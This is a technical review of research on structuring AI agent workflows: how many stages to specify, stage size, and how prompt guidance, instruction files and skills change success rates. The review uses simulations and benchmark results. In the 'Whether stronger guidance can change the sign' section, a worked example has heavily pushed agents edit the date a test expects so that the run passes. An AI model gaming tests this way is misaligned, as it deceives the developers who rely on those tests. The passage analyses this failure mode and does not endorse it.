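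### Where the stopping rule fails

Wang and colleagues name the inherited error as one of three situations in which their stopping rule no longer applies. Suppose half of the recoverable runs of the date program reach line 4 with a script that isolates the fault, and half with a misleading script. The agent finishes 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 60% overall. An extra check that raised the share of good scripts to three quarters would lift this to 70%, even if it left the same amount of work to do. This would reduce tail risk by 0.15, and $D(m)$ includes none of that reduction.

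Some evidence suggests that the path a run takes matters this much. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. Runs that kept closer to the tools typical of successful runs did better. Concluding that straying from those tools causes failure assumes that it isn't merely a symptom of a run already in trouble. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. If that is typical, the quality of the opening could affect the rest of the run more than the opening's length does.

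A second exception is that an instruction can affect the agent before the agent reaches it. Adding a line to the prompt makes it longer, draws attention away from the earlier lines, and may change how the agent understands the goal. An agent that can see line 8 of the date workflow, which asks for a new test, might write its reproduction script at line 3 as a permanent test and put effort into the wrong thing. Even a slight effect can make a stage much harder to justify. Suppose three stages each leave the run recoverable 92% of the time, and adding a fourth lowers all of them to 90%. The rule assigns the new stage a penalty of 0.08, but the total penalty for the specified stages rises by 0.17, so the stage has to remove twice as much tail risk to be worth adding. A harness that reveals each stage only when the agent reaches it avoids most of this problem.

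The third exception is a reliability cliff, a length beyond which the agent almost always fails. For example, an agent might have a tail risk of 0.1 on any remainder of up to 50 but a tail risk of 2 on anything longer, perhaps because it runs out of room for the text it must keep. With stages of length 20 and a stage cost of 0.08, the success rates for zero to five stages are 13.5, 12.5, 11.5, 71.2, 65.7 and 67.0%. Partial specification is again the best choice, by a wide margin over no workflow and a small one over full specification, because the third stage brings the remainder below the cliff. The first two stages leave the remainder above the cliff and only lower the success rate, so a developer who applies the rule one stage at a time stops at zero stages, with a success rate of 13.5%.

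In all three situations, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing candidate workflows directly. The candidates have to include both ends and be spread along the task. In the cliff example, a developer would find the best workflow by trying zero, three and five stages, but would conclude that structure is harmful after trying only zero, one and two. Direct comparison also doesn't require estimating $c$ or $k$, and it remains valid when a stage changes the earlier stages or the state the agent inherits.

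## How large each specified stage should be

The stopping rule treats a stage's length $s$ and cost $c$ as given, but the cost depends on the length. The first three lines of the date workflow could be a single stage ("reproduce the failure") or a dozen small ones, and an agent might handle one version much better than the other. Wang and colleagues trace stage cost to guidance that favours the wrong actions and to a mismatch between the progress a stage requires and the progress the agent can reliably make within its allowed attempts.

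### An upper limit on success

Suppose stage $t$ asks for an amount of progress $\ell_t$ and allows at most $M_t$ attempts. An attempt here is a small step that adds to the progress already made, not a fresh start. After $j$ attempts, the agent's expected progress lies in some interval, and its actual progress varies around the expected value with spread $\sigma_{t,j}$. Let $g_{t,j}$ be the distance from $\ell_t$ to that interval. The run stays recoverable only if the actual progress lands within a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ of $\ell_t$. The mismatch is

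$$\rho_t = \min_{1 \le j \le M_t} \frac{(g_{t,j} - \varepsilon_t)_+^2}{2\sigma_{t,j}^2}$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Theorem 1 then limits the success of a workflow with $T$ stages:

$$P(\text{success}) \le \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\eta_t + (\rho_t - \ln M_t)_+\big]\right)$$

The first term, $\eta_t$, is the boundary loss. It covers whatever goes wrong in passing from one sub-goal to the next, even when the sub-goal is a good size for the agent. Every stage incurs this loss, so it accumulates over long workflows. At 0.05 per stage, a workflow of twenty stages can succeed at most 37% of the time.

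The second term is the mismatch penalty. It grows with the square of the gap beyond the tolerance, so a sub-goal that is slightly too large adds little to the penalty, while one that is far too large is very unlikely to be reached. The logarithm accounts for the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability of at most $e^{-\rho_t}$ of landing close enough, then $M_t$ attempts together have a probability of at most $M_t e^{-\rho_t}$, and the negative logarithm of that is $\rho_t - \ln M_t$. Going from four attempts to forty therefore reduces the penalty by only 2.3, unless the extra attempts also bring the sub-goal within reach and so reduce $\rho_t$.

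Corollary 6 applies this to a task of length $L$ cut into $T$ equal stages. If one attempt has an expected progress between $r^-$ and $r^+$ and a spread of $\sigma$, then

$$-\ln P(\text{success}) \ge T\left[\eta + \left(\min_{1 \le j \le M} \frac{\big(\text{dist}(L/T,\,[jr^-, jr^+]) - \varepsilon\big)_+^2}{2j\sigma^2} - \ln M\right)_+\right]$$

The mismatch is zero when $L/T$ lies within the tolerance of a total that the agent can expect to reach in a whole number of attempts no greater than $M$. The penalty is zero over a wider range because $\ln M$ is subtracted first.

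The theorem gives only an upper bound on the success rate. A developer can discard a workflow whose bound is 1%, because it will fail at least 99% of the time, but a workflow whose bound is 100% may still fail every time. In the stopping rule, the two terms set a minimum for the stage cost $c$ but don't determine how far above that minimum it lies.

The theorem also assumes that overshooting a milestone is as bad as falling short of it, which is often untrue in the date program. An agent that fixes the fault when it is only supposed to be confirming the cause (line 5) has overshot, but the program works.

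### The addition simulation

Wang and colleagues test the principle on a task that uses no language model. An agent draws random whole numbers and must bring their total to 100. The harness divides the 100 into 1 to 20 sub-goals, and a stage succeeds once its running total is within 2 of its sub-goal. The stage fails if the total goes past that window or if four draws don't reach it, and a run passes only if every stage succeeds. The three agents draw numbers from 4 to 8, 5 to 11 and 6 to 14, with averages of 6, 8 and 10 respectively.

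The reported pass rate peaks at a different number of sub-goals for each agent, where the size of a sub-goal suits the size of the agent's steps. These rules determine the pass rate exactly when the number of sub-goals divides 100 evenly, which gives the following values:

| Sub-goals | Size of each | Mean step 6 | Mean step 8 | Mean step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 25 | 22.1% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
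| 5 | 20 | 38.8% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 12.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For the agent with the smallest steps, the pass rate falls to 3.1% at ten sub-goals and then rises to 12.3% at twenty. This agent usually needs two steps for a sub-goal of 10, and they often add up to more than 12, whereas any first step from 4 to 7 meets a sub-goal of 5. The pass rate depends on whether a sub-goal is close to a whole number of steps, so it can have more than one peak.

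The poor results with few sub-goals come from the draw limit. Each stage allows four draws, so the whole run allows 4 draws with one sub-goal and 80 with twenty. The first agent can cover at most 32 in four draws, so it cannot reach 50. Under Corollary 6, if the agent's expected progress per draw is exactly 6, the mismatch for a sub-goal of 50 is 18, the penalty is 16.6 per stage, and the limit on success is practically zero.

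With unlimited draws, though, the three agents would reach a single sub-goal of 100 about 82%, 62% and 50% of the time, more than any value in the table. Dividing the task therefore helps in the simulation mainly because it gives the agent more draws.

At the other end of the sweep, with twenty sub-goals, the mismatch penalty is zero for every agent, so it explains nothing. The penalty is zero because every mismatch is below $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Each sub-goal has size 5, so the first agent's mean step of 6 is within the tolerance and its mismatch is zero. The second agent's gap is 3, which is 1 beyond the tolerance, so its mismatch is $1/(2 \times 9)$, about 0.06. The third agent's gap is 5, which is 3 beyond the tolerance, so its mismatch is $9/(2 \times 16)$, about 0.28. With the smaller spread that remains after the simulation cuts off extreme draws, the third agent's mismatch would be 0.94,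 still below the threshold.

Boundary loss, as the theorem's appendix defines it, doesn't explain the decline either. It is an extra loss on top of the chance of landing in the window, and a stage in this simulation requires only landing in the window. Both terms are zero, so the theorem's limit is 100%, yet two of the three agents almost never pass. They fail because a single step often overshoots a small sub-goal. The second agent gets through a sub-goal of 5 only 40% of the time and the third only 16%, so they almost never complete twenty such stages in a row. The main text of the preprint seems to use "boundary loss" more loosely, for any failure that every stage risks. Boundary loss in that sense would depend on the size of the sub-goal, and the theorem would no longer predict it.

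In a further experiment with four sub-goals, raising the number of draws per stage from 1 to 10 increases the pass rate, but the gains soon level off because extra draws can't undo an overshoot. In another with ten sub-goals, widening the tolerance also increases the pass rate but reduces accuracy. At a tolerance of 10, any first step completes a sub-goal of 10, so the agent with a mean step of 6 passes every time and finishes at around 60 instead of 100.

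A run in this simulation can therefore pass without reaching the target. Even at the standard tolerance of 2, the first agent's passing runs with twenty sub-goals end at about 116 on average. Wang and colleagues record this error separately and find that it grows with the number of sub-goals. A developer who checks each stage leniently should expect a similar problem, where every check passes but the final result is wrong.

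### One to ten steps on Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 experiment tested real agents with workflows of one to ten steps in the prompt. One language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote all ten workflows for each task based on the task's instructions. A second model, GLM-5, then attempted the task once with each workflow, and the benchmark's own tests were used to judge whether it succeeded. The pass rate rose with the number of steps up to six, then declined.

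Wang and colleagues picked 36 tasks that are moderately difficult for GLM-5 according to the public leaderboard, since tasks that always or never succeed can't show an effect. They then dropped four that scored zero at every step count, which raises every pass rate by an eighth but doesn't change which step count scores highest. Choosing tasks of moderate difficulty for one model makes the effect look larger than it would on the whole benchmark, and the best number of steps could differ on easier or harder tasks.

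The bigger problem is noise, because each pass rate comes from only about 32 runs, one per task. A pass rate near 50% then has a standard error of 8.8 percentage points. Treating the tasks as fixed and using their leaderboard success rates lowers this to about 7.4 points, which gives the difference between two step counts a standard error of about 10. Even if the number of steps had no effect, the best of the ten step counts would on average beat the mean by about 11 points and the worst by about 23. Chance is less likely to produce a smooth rise and fall over neighbouring step counts than one high point, but the data aren't enough to establish that six steps are better than four or eight. Guo and colleagues note that official submissions to the benchmark run every task five times, and doing so here would have cut the standard error of each pass rate from 7.4 points to about 3.3.

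The sweep also changes more than the size of the steps. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a separate workflow for each step count instead of dividing the same steps more finely, so the six-step version may simply contain better advice than the three-step one. It also wrote the workflows from the instructions alone, without looking at the files. That may matter, because in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), when web agents revised their plans after exploring, the new plans matched human-written ones less closely, but the agents completed more of the sub-goals in them.

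The simulation's explanation for the low end doesn't apply to Terminal-Bench either. Every run had 50 turns, whether its workflow had one step or ten, so a short workflow didn't give the agent fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the steps of a short workflow are too large to complete reliably, but an agent can divide a large step itself. A short workflow might also do worse because it contains less information. The sweep didn't include runs without a workflow, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Every workflow in it covers the whole task, so the sweep tests how finely to divide a task, not how much of it to leave to the agent.

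### Other experiments on dividing tasks

A more careful experiment also had its best results in the middle, but it didn't show that the middle is best either. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, gave agents invented cross-border sales and asked for the correct tax treatment, which takes five decisions. Santos kept the decisions, tools and checks the same and varied only the number of workers that shared the decisions. Each worker was a separate call to the model that saw a limited part of the case. On 40 cases with five runs each, accuracy was 72% with one worker, 83% with two, 83% with three and 77% with five.

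Santos had decided in advance that the hypothesis would count as supported only if a middle arrangement clearly beat both extremes. The middle arrangement led five workers by 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.5 to 12.5) included zero, so the result did not meet that criterion. Santos estimates that about 90 cases would be enough to settle the question.

Where runs first went wrong is perhaps more informative than the totals. With one worker, 23 runs first went wrong in deciding which country's tax applied, and 33 in the final decision, which combines the other four. With two workers, the errors about country disappeared and those in the final decision fell to 19. With five workers, final-decision errors rose to 39, because the last worker had to reconcile four records it hadn't produced. The best place for a boundary was between gathering the facts and combining them, which depends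 on the structure of this task and can't be found by counting stages.

*Modular Task Decomposition and Dynamic Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that planning efficiency is highest with five or six sub-tasks. The similarity to the six steps on Terminal-Bench is probably a coincidence, since a "sub-task" in one study has no fixed relation to a "step" in another.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is the clearest case against the view that intermediate-sized stages work best. It divides a task into the smallest possible steps and gives an agent one step at a time. For a million stages to all succeed half the time, each stage's chance of failure has to be below 0.0000007. That is feasible only if the model does each step almost perfectly and errors can be caught before they spread. The study takes the definition of a step as given, but a developer of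 a software-repair agent rarely has such a definition.

### How often an agent should plan

Several studies vary how often an agent writes a new plan. This is related to stage size, because an agent that replans every four steps follows each plan for four steps. However, the agent sets the sub-goals in these plans itself and can change them.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and told it to plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. It scored 0.343 without planning, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often, apparently because it kept changing its plan.

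Paglieri and colleagues describe this middle optimum as consistent across models and tasks, but their appendix has exceptions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did sharply worse the more it planned in two of the three environments. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task when it never planned or planned about once.

*PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, found that its agent, which follows instructions in a simple grid world, succeeded most often when it updated its plan at every step. The success rate fell by about 15% when the agent updated its plan every five steps. However, the agent had been trained with updates at every step, so the comparison favours that setting.

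When an agent replans can matter more than how often. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned only when its partner did something unexpected. In one setting it scored 1,533 with about two new plans per episode, while three other methods scored 1,480 to 1,510 with 43 to 169. Scores there varied little across a very wide range of frequencies. Likewise, after training on when to plan, the 8B model of Paglieri and colleagues scored 0.387, slightly above the best fixed schedule for the model nearly nine times its size. A fixed number of equal stages cannot adjust the timing of new plans in this way.

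Research on hierarchical control, where one part of a system sets sub-goals and another pursues them, suggests that the best spacing of sub-goals depends on the task and that a broad range works about equally well. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), a simulated robot crossed the largest maze best with two intermediate sub-goals, while tasks that involved handling objects went best with one and got worse with more. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the distance to the next sub-goal. Performance was poor at very short distances and sometimes at very long ones, but changed little in between.

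Making a stage too small may do more harm than making it too large. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) studied a language model with an internal component that sets sub-goals for the model's computation. When the sub-goal changed at every step, the model's prediction error was 1.674, worse than the 1.640 it had with no sub-goals. Keeping each sub-goal for three steps lowered the error to 1.544, and keeping it somewhat too long did less harm than changing it too soon. If agents behave similarly, which nobody has shown, a developer unsure about the size of a stage should make it larger.

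For now, developers set the size of each stage by rules of thumb. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains agents on household tasks with a limit of 50 turns. The training discourages sub-goals that last only one turn, which amount to having no sub-goals, and those that last more than eight. The figure of eight comes from dividing the 50 turns by the average number of sub-goals in solved tasks, and the paper describes it as a heuristic, not a tuned optimum.

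## How instructions within a stage help or mislead

Even in a stage of a sensible size, instructions can steer the agent towards the wrong actions, which Wang and colleagues name as the other source of stage cost. In the date program, their advice to make the smallest change that passes the evaluation works well if the fault is a wrong format string, but it steers the agent towards a patch that hides the symptom if the fault is in the time-zone library.

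### The retention gap

Theorem 2 treats guidance as a change in the probability of each possible run of a stage. Without guidance, the agent produces run $\tau$ with probability $Q_0(\tau)$. Guidance gives each run a nonnegative weight $W(\tau)$, and the run's new probability is proportional to $Q_0(\tau)W(\tau)$. A rule that fully prevents an action gives weight zero to every run containing that action.

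Let $p$ be the unguided probability that the stage leaves the task recoverable. Let $\bar W_{\text{rec}}$ be the average weight of the recoverable runs and $\bar W_{\text{bad}}$ the average weight of the others, using the unguided probabilities for both averages. After weighting, the recoverable runs have a total of $p\,\bar W_{\text{rec}}$ and the others $(1-p)\,\bar W_{\text{bad}}$. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels when the first total is divided by the second, so the new probability $p'$ satisfies

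$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\bar W_{\text{rec}}}{\bar W_{\text{bad}}}$$

Taking logarithms gives the theorem's identity:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \ln \bar W_{\text{rec}} - \ln \bar W_{\text{bad}}$$

$\Gamma$ is the retention gap. Guidance helps when it is positive and harms when it is negative.

Suppose an unguided agent leaves the run recoverable 60% of the time, and the guidance gives recoverable runs an average weight of 1 and the others 0.5. Of 1,000 runs, the 600 recoverable ones still count as 600 and the other 400 count as 200, so the probability of a recoverable run rises to 600/800, or 75%. The odds double from 1.5 to 3, and the gap is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With the weights reversed, the recoverable runs count as 300 and the others as 400, and the probability falls to about 43%. The stage cost is 0.51 without guidance, 0.29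 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

For a stage that rarely fails, doubling the odds of success roughly halves the cost. In the earlier example, guidance that doubles the odds at every stage lowers the cost from 0.08 to about 0.04 and raises the best number of stages from three to four. Guidance that halves the odds raises the cost to about 0.15 and leaves only the first stage worth specifying. This calculation assumes the guidance ends with the specified stages. But a rule in the prompt usually stays in force after the handover, so it also affects the tail risk of the remainder. Wang and colleagues treat that risk as a property of the agent alone.

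The identity is Bayes' rule in another form. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, $W(\tau)$ can stand for the probability that a filter keeps run $\tau$. Then $p'$ is the probability that a run is recoverable given that the filter kept it, and the ratio of the average weights is the likelihood ratio. The theorem is therefore correct, but no experiment could contradict it, because any change in a stage's success rate corresponds to some retention gap. Developers also can't use it to predict which instructions have a positive gap. They have to run the stage with and without the instruction, and the gap is then just the measured difference in log-odds.

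The gap also depends on the task and on the state in which the stage begins. Suppose the probability of success without the instruction is 60% on every task, and the instruction doubles the odds on some tasks and halves them on the rest. It then helps on average only if it doubles the odds on more than about 53% of the tasks.

### Whether stronger guidance can change the sign

Wang and colleagues also claim that stronger guidance increases the size of the gap but never changes its sign, so good guidance gets better as it gets stronger and bad guidance gets worse. Their appendix doesn't prove this, because its results compare guidance of one fixed strength with no guidance, and its conditions don't restrict how the weights change as the strength grows.

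The claim is false in general. Suppose the advice is to make small changes, and a run scores higher the smaller its change is. A run with score $u$ has weight $x^u$, where $x$ is the strength of the advice and $x = 1$ means no advice. All the recoverable runs of the date program make small repairs and score 1. Of the unrecoverable runs, 90% rewrite much of the program and score 0. The other 10% edit the date that the test expects, which is the smallest change, and score 2.

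| Strength $x$ | Average weight, recoverable | Average weight, unrecoverable | Retention gap | Probability of staying recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | +0.51 | 71% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.9 | −0.72 | 42% |

Moderate pressure from an instruction helps because it discourages rewriting, but strong pressure favours tampering with the test. The effect can't switch from helpful to harmful if every recoverable run scores higher than every unrecoverable one, but a developer can rarely be sure of that. An instruction that helps when the prompt mentions it once may therefore do harm when repeated in capitals.

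The simulated test of guidance doesn't settle the question, because it varies the agent's options and not the strength of the guidance. In this version of the addition task, the agent has between one and ten kinds of step, with average sizes from 4 to 14.8. Aligned guidance picks the kind whose average is closest to the distance left, misaligned guidance picks the one farthest from it, and a third policy chooses at random. The pass rate rises with the number of kinds only under aligned guidance. As expected, misaligned guidance does worse than random choice.

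### The chart-reading experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested guidance on a language model. The model had to analyse charts of six types (box, line, scatter, histogram, violin and heatmap) using only a truncated text version of each chart's data, without seeing the image. The prompt contained from 0 to 10 extra rules, and the model analysed each chart three times at each number of rules. A second model then judged whether each analysis stayed within what the text supported or was a hallucination. An analysis counted as a hallucination if it made unsupported claims, overstated visual details or failed to acknowledge how little the first model could see.

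The rules came from two sets. The "aligned" rules required the model to respect the limits of what it could see and to avoid unsupported claims. The "misaligned" rules were general requirements for an analysis, the kind a developer might write in good faith. A third condition drew rules from both sets with equal probability.

The hallucination rate stayed near 0.35 however many aligned rules there were, but rose from 0.20 to nearly 0.90 as the number of misaligned rules grew. The mixed condition fell in between.

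Each point covers only 18 analyses (three trials on each of six charts), or fewer where an output was invalid. If 6 of the 18 are hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval is 16% to 56%, and if 16 are, it is 67% to 97%. Both intervals treat the analyses as independent, though three of them share each chart. The rise under misaligned rules is therefore too large to be noise, but most differences between neighbouring points could be noise.

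The different starting points also make the results harder to interpret. With no rules, all the conditions use the same prompt, so the curves should start together, yet one starts at 0.20 and the other near 0.35. The difference is about three analyses out of 18, or roughly one standard error, and is probably chance. If the true starting rate is 0.35, the aligned rules did nothing, and if it is 0.20, they made the model somewhat worse. Neither fits the prediction that adding aligned guidance reduces hallucination. The aligned rules may have had little to add because the fixed part of the prompt already instructed the model to state what it could not infer and not to invent details.

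The rise under misaligned rules could also come from the number of requirements, without stronger guidance amplifying anything. The judge gives the whole analysis one label, and each additional requirement gives the model another chance to include an unsupported claim. If each rule independently had a 19% chance of producing one, ten rules would raise the rate from 0.20 to 0.90. Under either explanation, ten reasonable-sounding requirements can lead a model to make unsupported claims when it lacks the evidence to meet them.

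### Instruction files in code repositories

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically contains an overview of the code, the build and test commands, and the project's conventions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help, using 300 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four agents attempted each task once per condition.

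Files that the agents generated for themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, but neither change was statistically significant. Files written by the developers raised it by 2.4%, which was not significant either (p = 0.21), although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. These results are compatible with a true gain of up to about 6% from the developers' files. The generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

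The files changed what the agents did. Agents used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. In terms of Theorem 2, the files changed the weights of many runs, but the runs that would succeed gained about as much as those that would fail. A developer therefore can't tell whether an instruction helps by checking only whether the agent follows it.

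*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions on real changes to three Python projects: no instructions, the whole context file in every prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could consult. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times per condition. With no instructions, Claude Code passed 53% of its runs and Codex 59%. The figures were 56% and 57% with the whole file, and 56% and 53% with topic pages. The experiment was small, and Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

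In four near misses, where the agent failed only a few tests, it had made an engineering error, such as connecting a check wrongly when it already knew the rule. No fact in the file would have prevented that. Guidance can only make good runs more likely, and if an agent seldom produces a good run and the file doesn't distinguish it from a bad one, the gap stays near zero.

One instruction did seem useful. The file for the compiler project opshin included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the whole file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic page, when it also finished about 24% sooner. This covers only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact. It is plausible, though, because the agent could otherwise learn how long the suite takes only by waiting.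 The stopping rule does not count such a saving.

### Written skills

Instructions help much more when they supply a procedure the model doesn't know. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks, often with scripts, templates or examples, that an agent can open when needed. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for them. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. If these averages are treated as single probabilities, the odds of passing almost exactly doubled, as in the first calculation above.

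Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering and 9.7 on mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since models have seen a great deal of code and mathematics but little about topics such as processing scientific signals. That would also help explain why instruction files did so little for agents working on Python projects.

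The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the reviewers who selected tasks for the benchmark rejected those on which the conditions showed no measurable difference. Part of the gain may also come from the scripts in a skill rather than its instructions.

Li and colleagues report that skills with at most three modules outperformed larger bundles. This fits the view that an instruction should be added only if there is a good reason for it. However, each task has its own bundle, so tasks with large bundles may also differ in other ways.

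Who writes the instructions also makes a difference. Three of the combinations also ran in a condition where the agent first wrote its own skills and then used only those. Their pass rates fell 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points below the rates with no skills, while the selected skills raised the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some put effort into writing them that they needed for the task, and some followed confidently worded but wrong advice. Together with the poor results from generated instruction files, this suggests that a model gains little from instructions it could have written itself.

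Even well-chosen skills can mislead on particular tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. It links the largest drops to tasks that the model already did well, where the skill conflicted with an approach that worked.

### What happens as instructions multiply

An agent can also fail because it has more instructions than it can follow at once. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at a time. As the number of instructions grew, the share of individual instructions followed stayed fairly stable, but the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell steadily. The same happened in programming tasks, where the code also had to pass its tests.

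Much of this decline comes from multiplying the success rates for each instruction. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites that study's finding that 21% of answers satisfied all ten instructions, as checked by a program. If the instructions were independent, following each one 86% of the time would be enough to produce that figure. A model acting as judge put the share at 66%. That judge was assessing compliance, not hallucination, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about the chart experiment, for which Wang and colleagues describe no human check of the judge's labels.

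When lists get much longer, models stop following all the rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, as well as their format and place in the prompt. According to Kutomanov, once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, whatever the format. On another benchmark, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words, the best of 20 models in 2025 included 68% of them. Some reasoning models made almost no errors up to a certain number of words, then got worse quickly. Kutomanov's own experiment asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace words in a meaningless text following a list of rules. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules. Newer models can presumably handle more.

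These studies mostly measure whether a model obeys instructions, not whether it succeeds at the task. A model that forgets a formatting rule may repair a program just as well, and one that forgets a bad rule would do better. The more relevant danger is that a harmless-looking rule interferes with the work. Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which requirements on the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 93% to 27%. This shows how bad the interference can be, but a result from one model doesn't show how common it is.

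For a workflow with ten stages and a few rules in each, the number of instructions is probably a minor problem for a current model. The chart experiment never used more than ten extra rules, and the harm there seems to have come from the model trying to follow them.

### Biases that come from the workflow

A workflow's rule for which results to keep can also steer an agent. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. The agent chose each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the result. If a change beat the best design so far, the agent kept it. Otherwise, it had to undo the change and try something else.

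The agent became very cautious. Its first accepted change accounted for about 80% of the total gain on the first dataset. After the first 13 experiments, only six of the next 29 led to improvements, averaging 0.17 percentage points each. In the later phases, it always extended the current best design rather than returning to an earlier branch.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this to the workflow. Its rule of keeping only immediate improvements makes the search greedy, so it can't combine two changes that each fail alone but would work together. In the terms of Theorem 2, the rule gives zero weight to every run that has to pass through a worse design. Any agent that followed the rule would look greedy, regardless of how it would have searched without it.

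They attribute two other habits to the model: retreating to small changes after a bold one failed, and relying on a few familiar papers. Late in the project, the agent wrote in its notes that it needed a completely different kind of design, but it then proposed another variation on the current one. The rule allowed it to try something different, so it is hard to blame the rule for the agent's caution here.

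The workflow's influence was clearest when the researchers changed it. With the same model, the share of experiments that altered the network's code rather than its settings rose from 5% to 76%. But the researchers gave the agent access to the scientific literature, allowed it to edit code and encouraged new mechanisms all at once, so the rise can't be attributed to any one change. The list of biases and their sources is also a judgement about one run of one agent. Safdar and Saadeldin call it a hypothesis, and propose to test it by running the same agent on the same problem under several workflows.

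## Direct tests of specifying only the opening stages

Badly sized stages and misleading instructions are reasons a workflow might do better if it specified only the opening stages, but they don't show that it would. Wang and colleagues test this directly in a simulation that varies how many opening stages the harness specifies, and in a single real task that an agent attempted with a short workflow and with a long one.

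### A simulation with the rest left as one stage

The simulation reuses the addition task and its three agents, which must reach a total of 100. The harness now sets goals of a fixed size, such as 20, for only the opening stages and leaves the rest as one last stage. With two specified stages of 20, the stage goals are 20, 20 and 60. Each stage must still end within 2 of its goal, but the agent now has ten draws per stage instead of four. Wang and colleagues also ran the simulation with goals of 10 and 25.

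They report that the pass rate has a single peak for every agent, and that the peak comes earlier for stronger agents, meaning those with larger steps. The simulation's rules determine the pass rates, so a reader can calculate them. The table gives the results for goals of 20. Its last three columns show the results without the limit of ten draws, with everything else unchanged.

| Specified stages | Remainder | Mean step 6 | Mean step 8 | Mean step 10 | Mean step 6, no limit | Mean step 8, no limit | Mean step 10, no limit |
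|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | under 0.1% | 38% | 82% | 62% | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | under 0.1% | 28% | 29% | 68% | 36% | 29% |
| 2 | 60 | 45% | 20% | 17% | 56% | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 40 | 46% | 12% | 10% | 46% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 20 | 39% | 6% | 6% | 39% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 39% | 6% | 6% | 39% | 6% | 6% |

With the limit in place, the calculation matches the report. The best number of stages to specify is three for the weakest agent, one for the middle agent and none for the strongest. Specifying part of the workflow therefore works better than specifying all or none of it for the weakest and middle agents. The strongest agent passes 38% of the time with no workflow and only 6% with a full one.

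The last two rows are identical because a remainder of 20 is the same as a fifth stage of 20. (The final row assumes that the simulation drops the empty stage left over when the goals cover the whole task. Read literally, the rules would require one more draw there, which would always overshoot.) In this simulation the remainder is a longer stage in which the agent draws from the same numbers under the same rules. The agent can't set itself smaller goals along the way, as a language model could.

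### Why the peak appears

In ten draws, the weakest agent covers 60 on average and 80 at most, so it can never reach 100 without a workflow. After one specified stage, it has to cover the remaining 80 by landing between 78 and 82, which it does about once in 30 million attempts. After two stages, the remainder is 60, its average for ten draws, and the pass rate rises to 45%. The other two agents average 80 and 100 in ten draws, and each does best when the remainder equals its average.

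The other goal sizes give the same pattern. With goals of 10, the best number of stages is four for the weakest agent, two for the middle agent and none for the strongest. With goals of 25, it is two, one and none. The weakest agent's remainder is 60 with goals of 10 and 50 with goals of 25, and the middle agent's is 80 and 75. In each case the best workflow is about the shortest one that brings the remainder within reach of ten draws.

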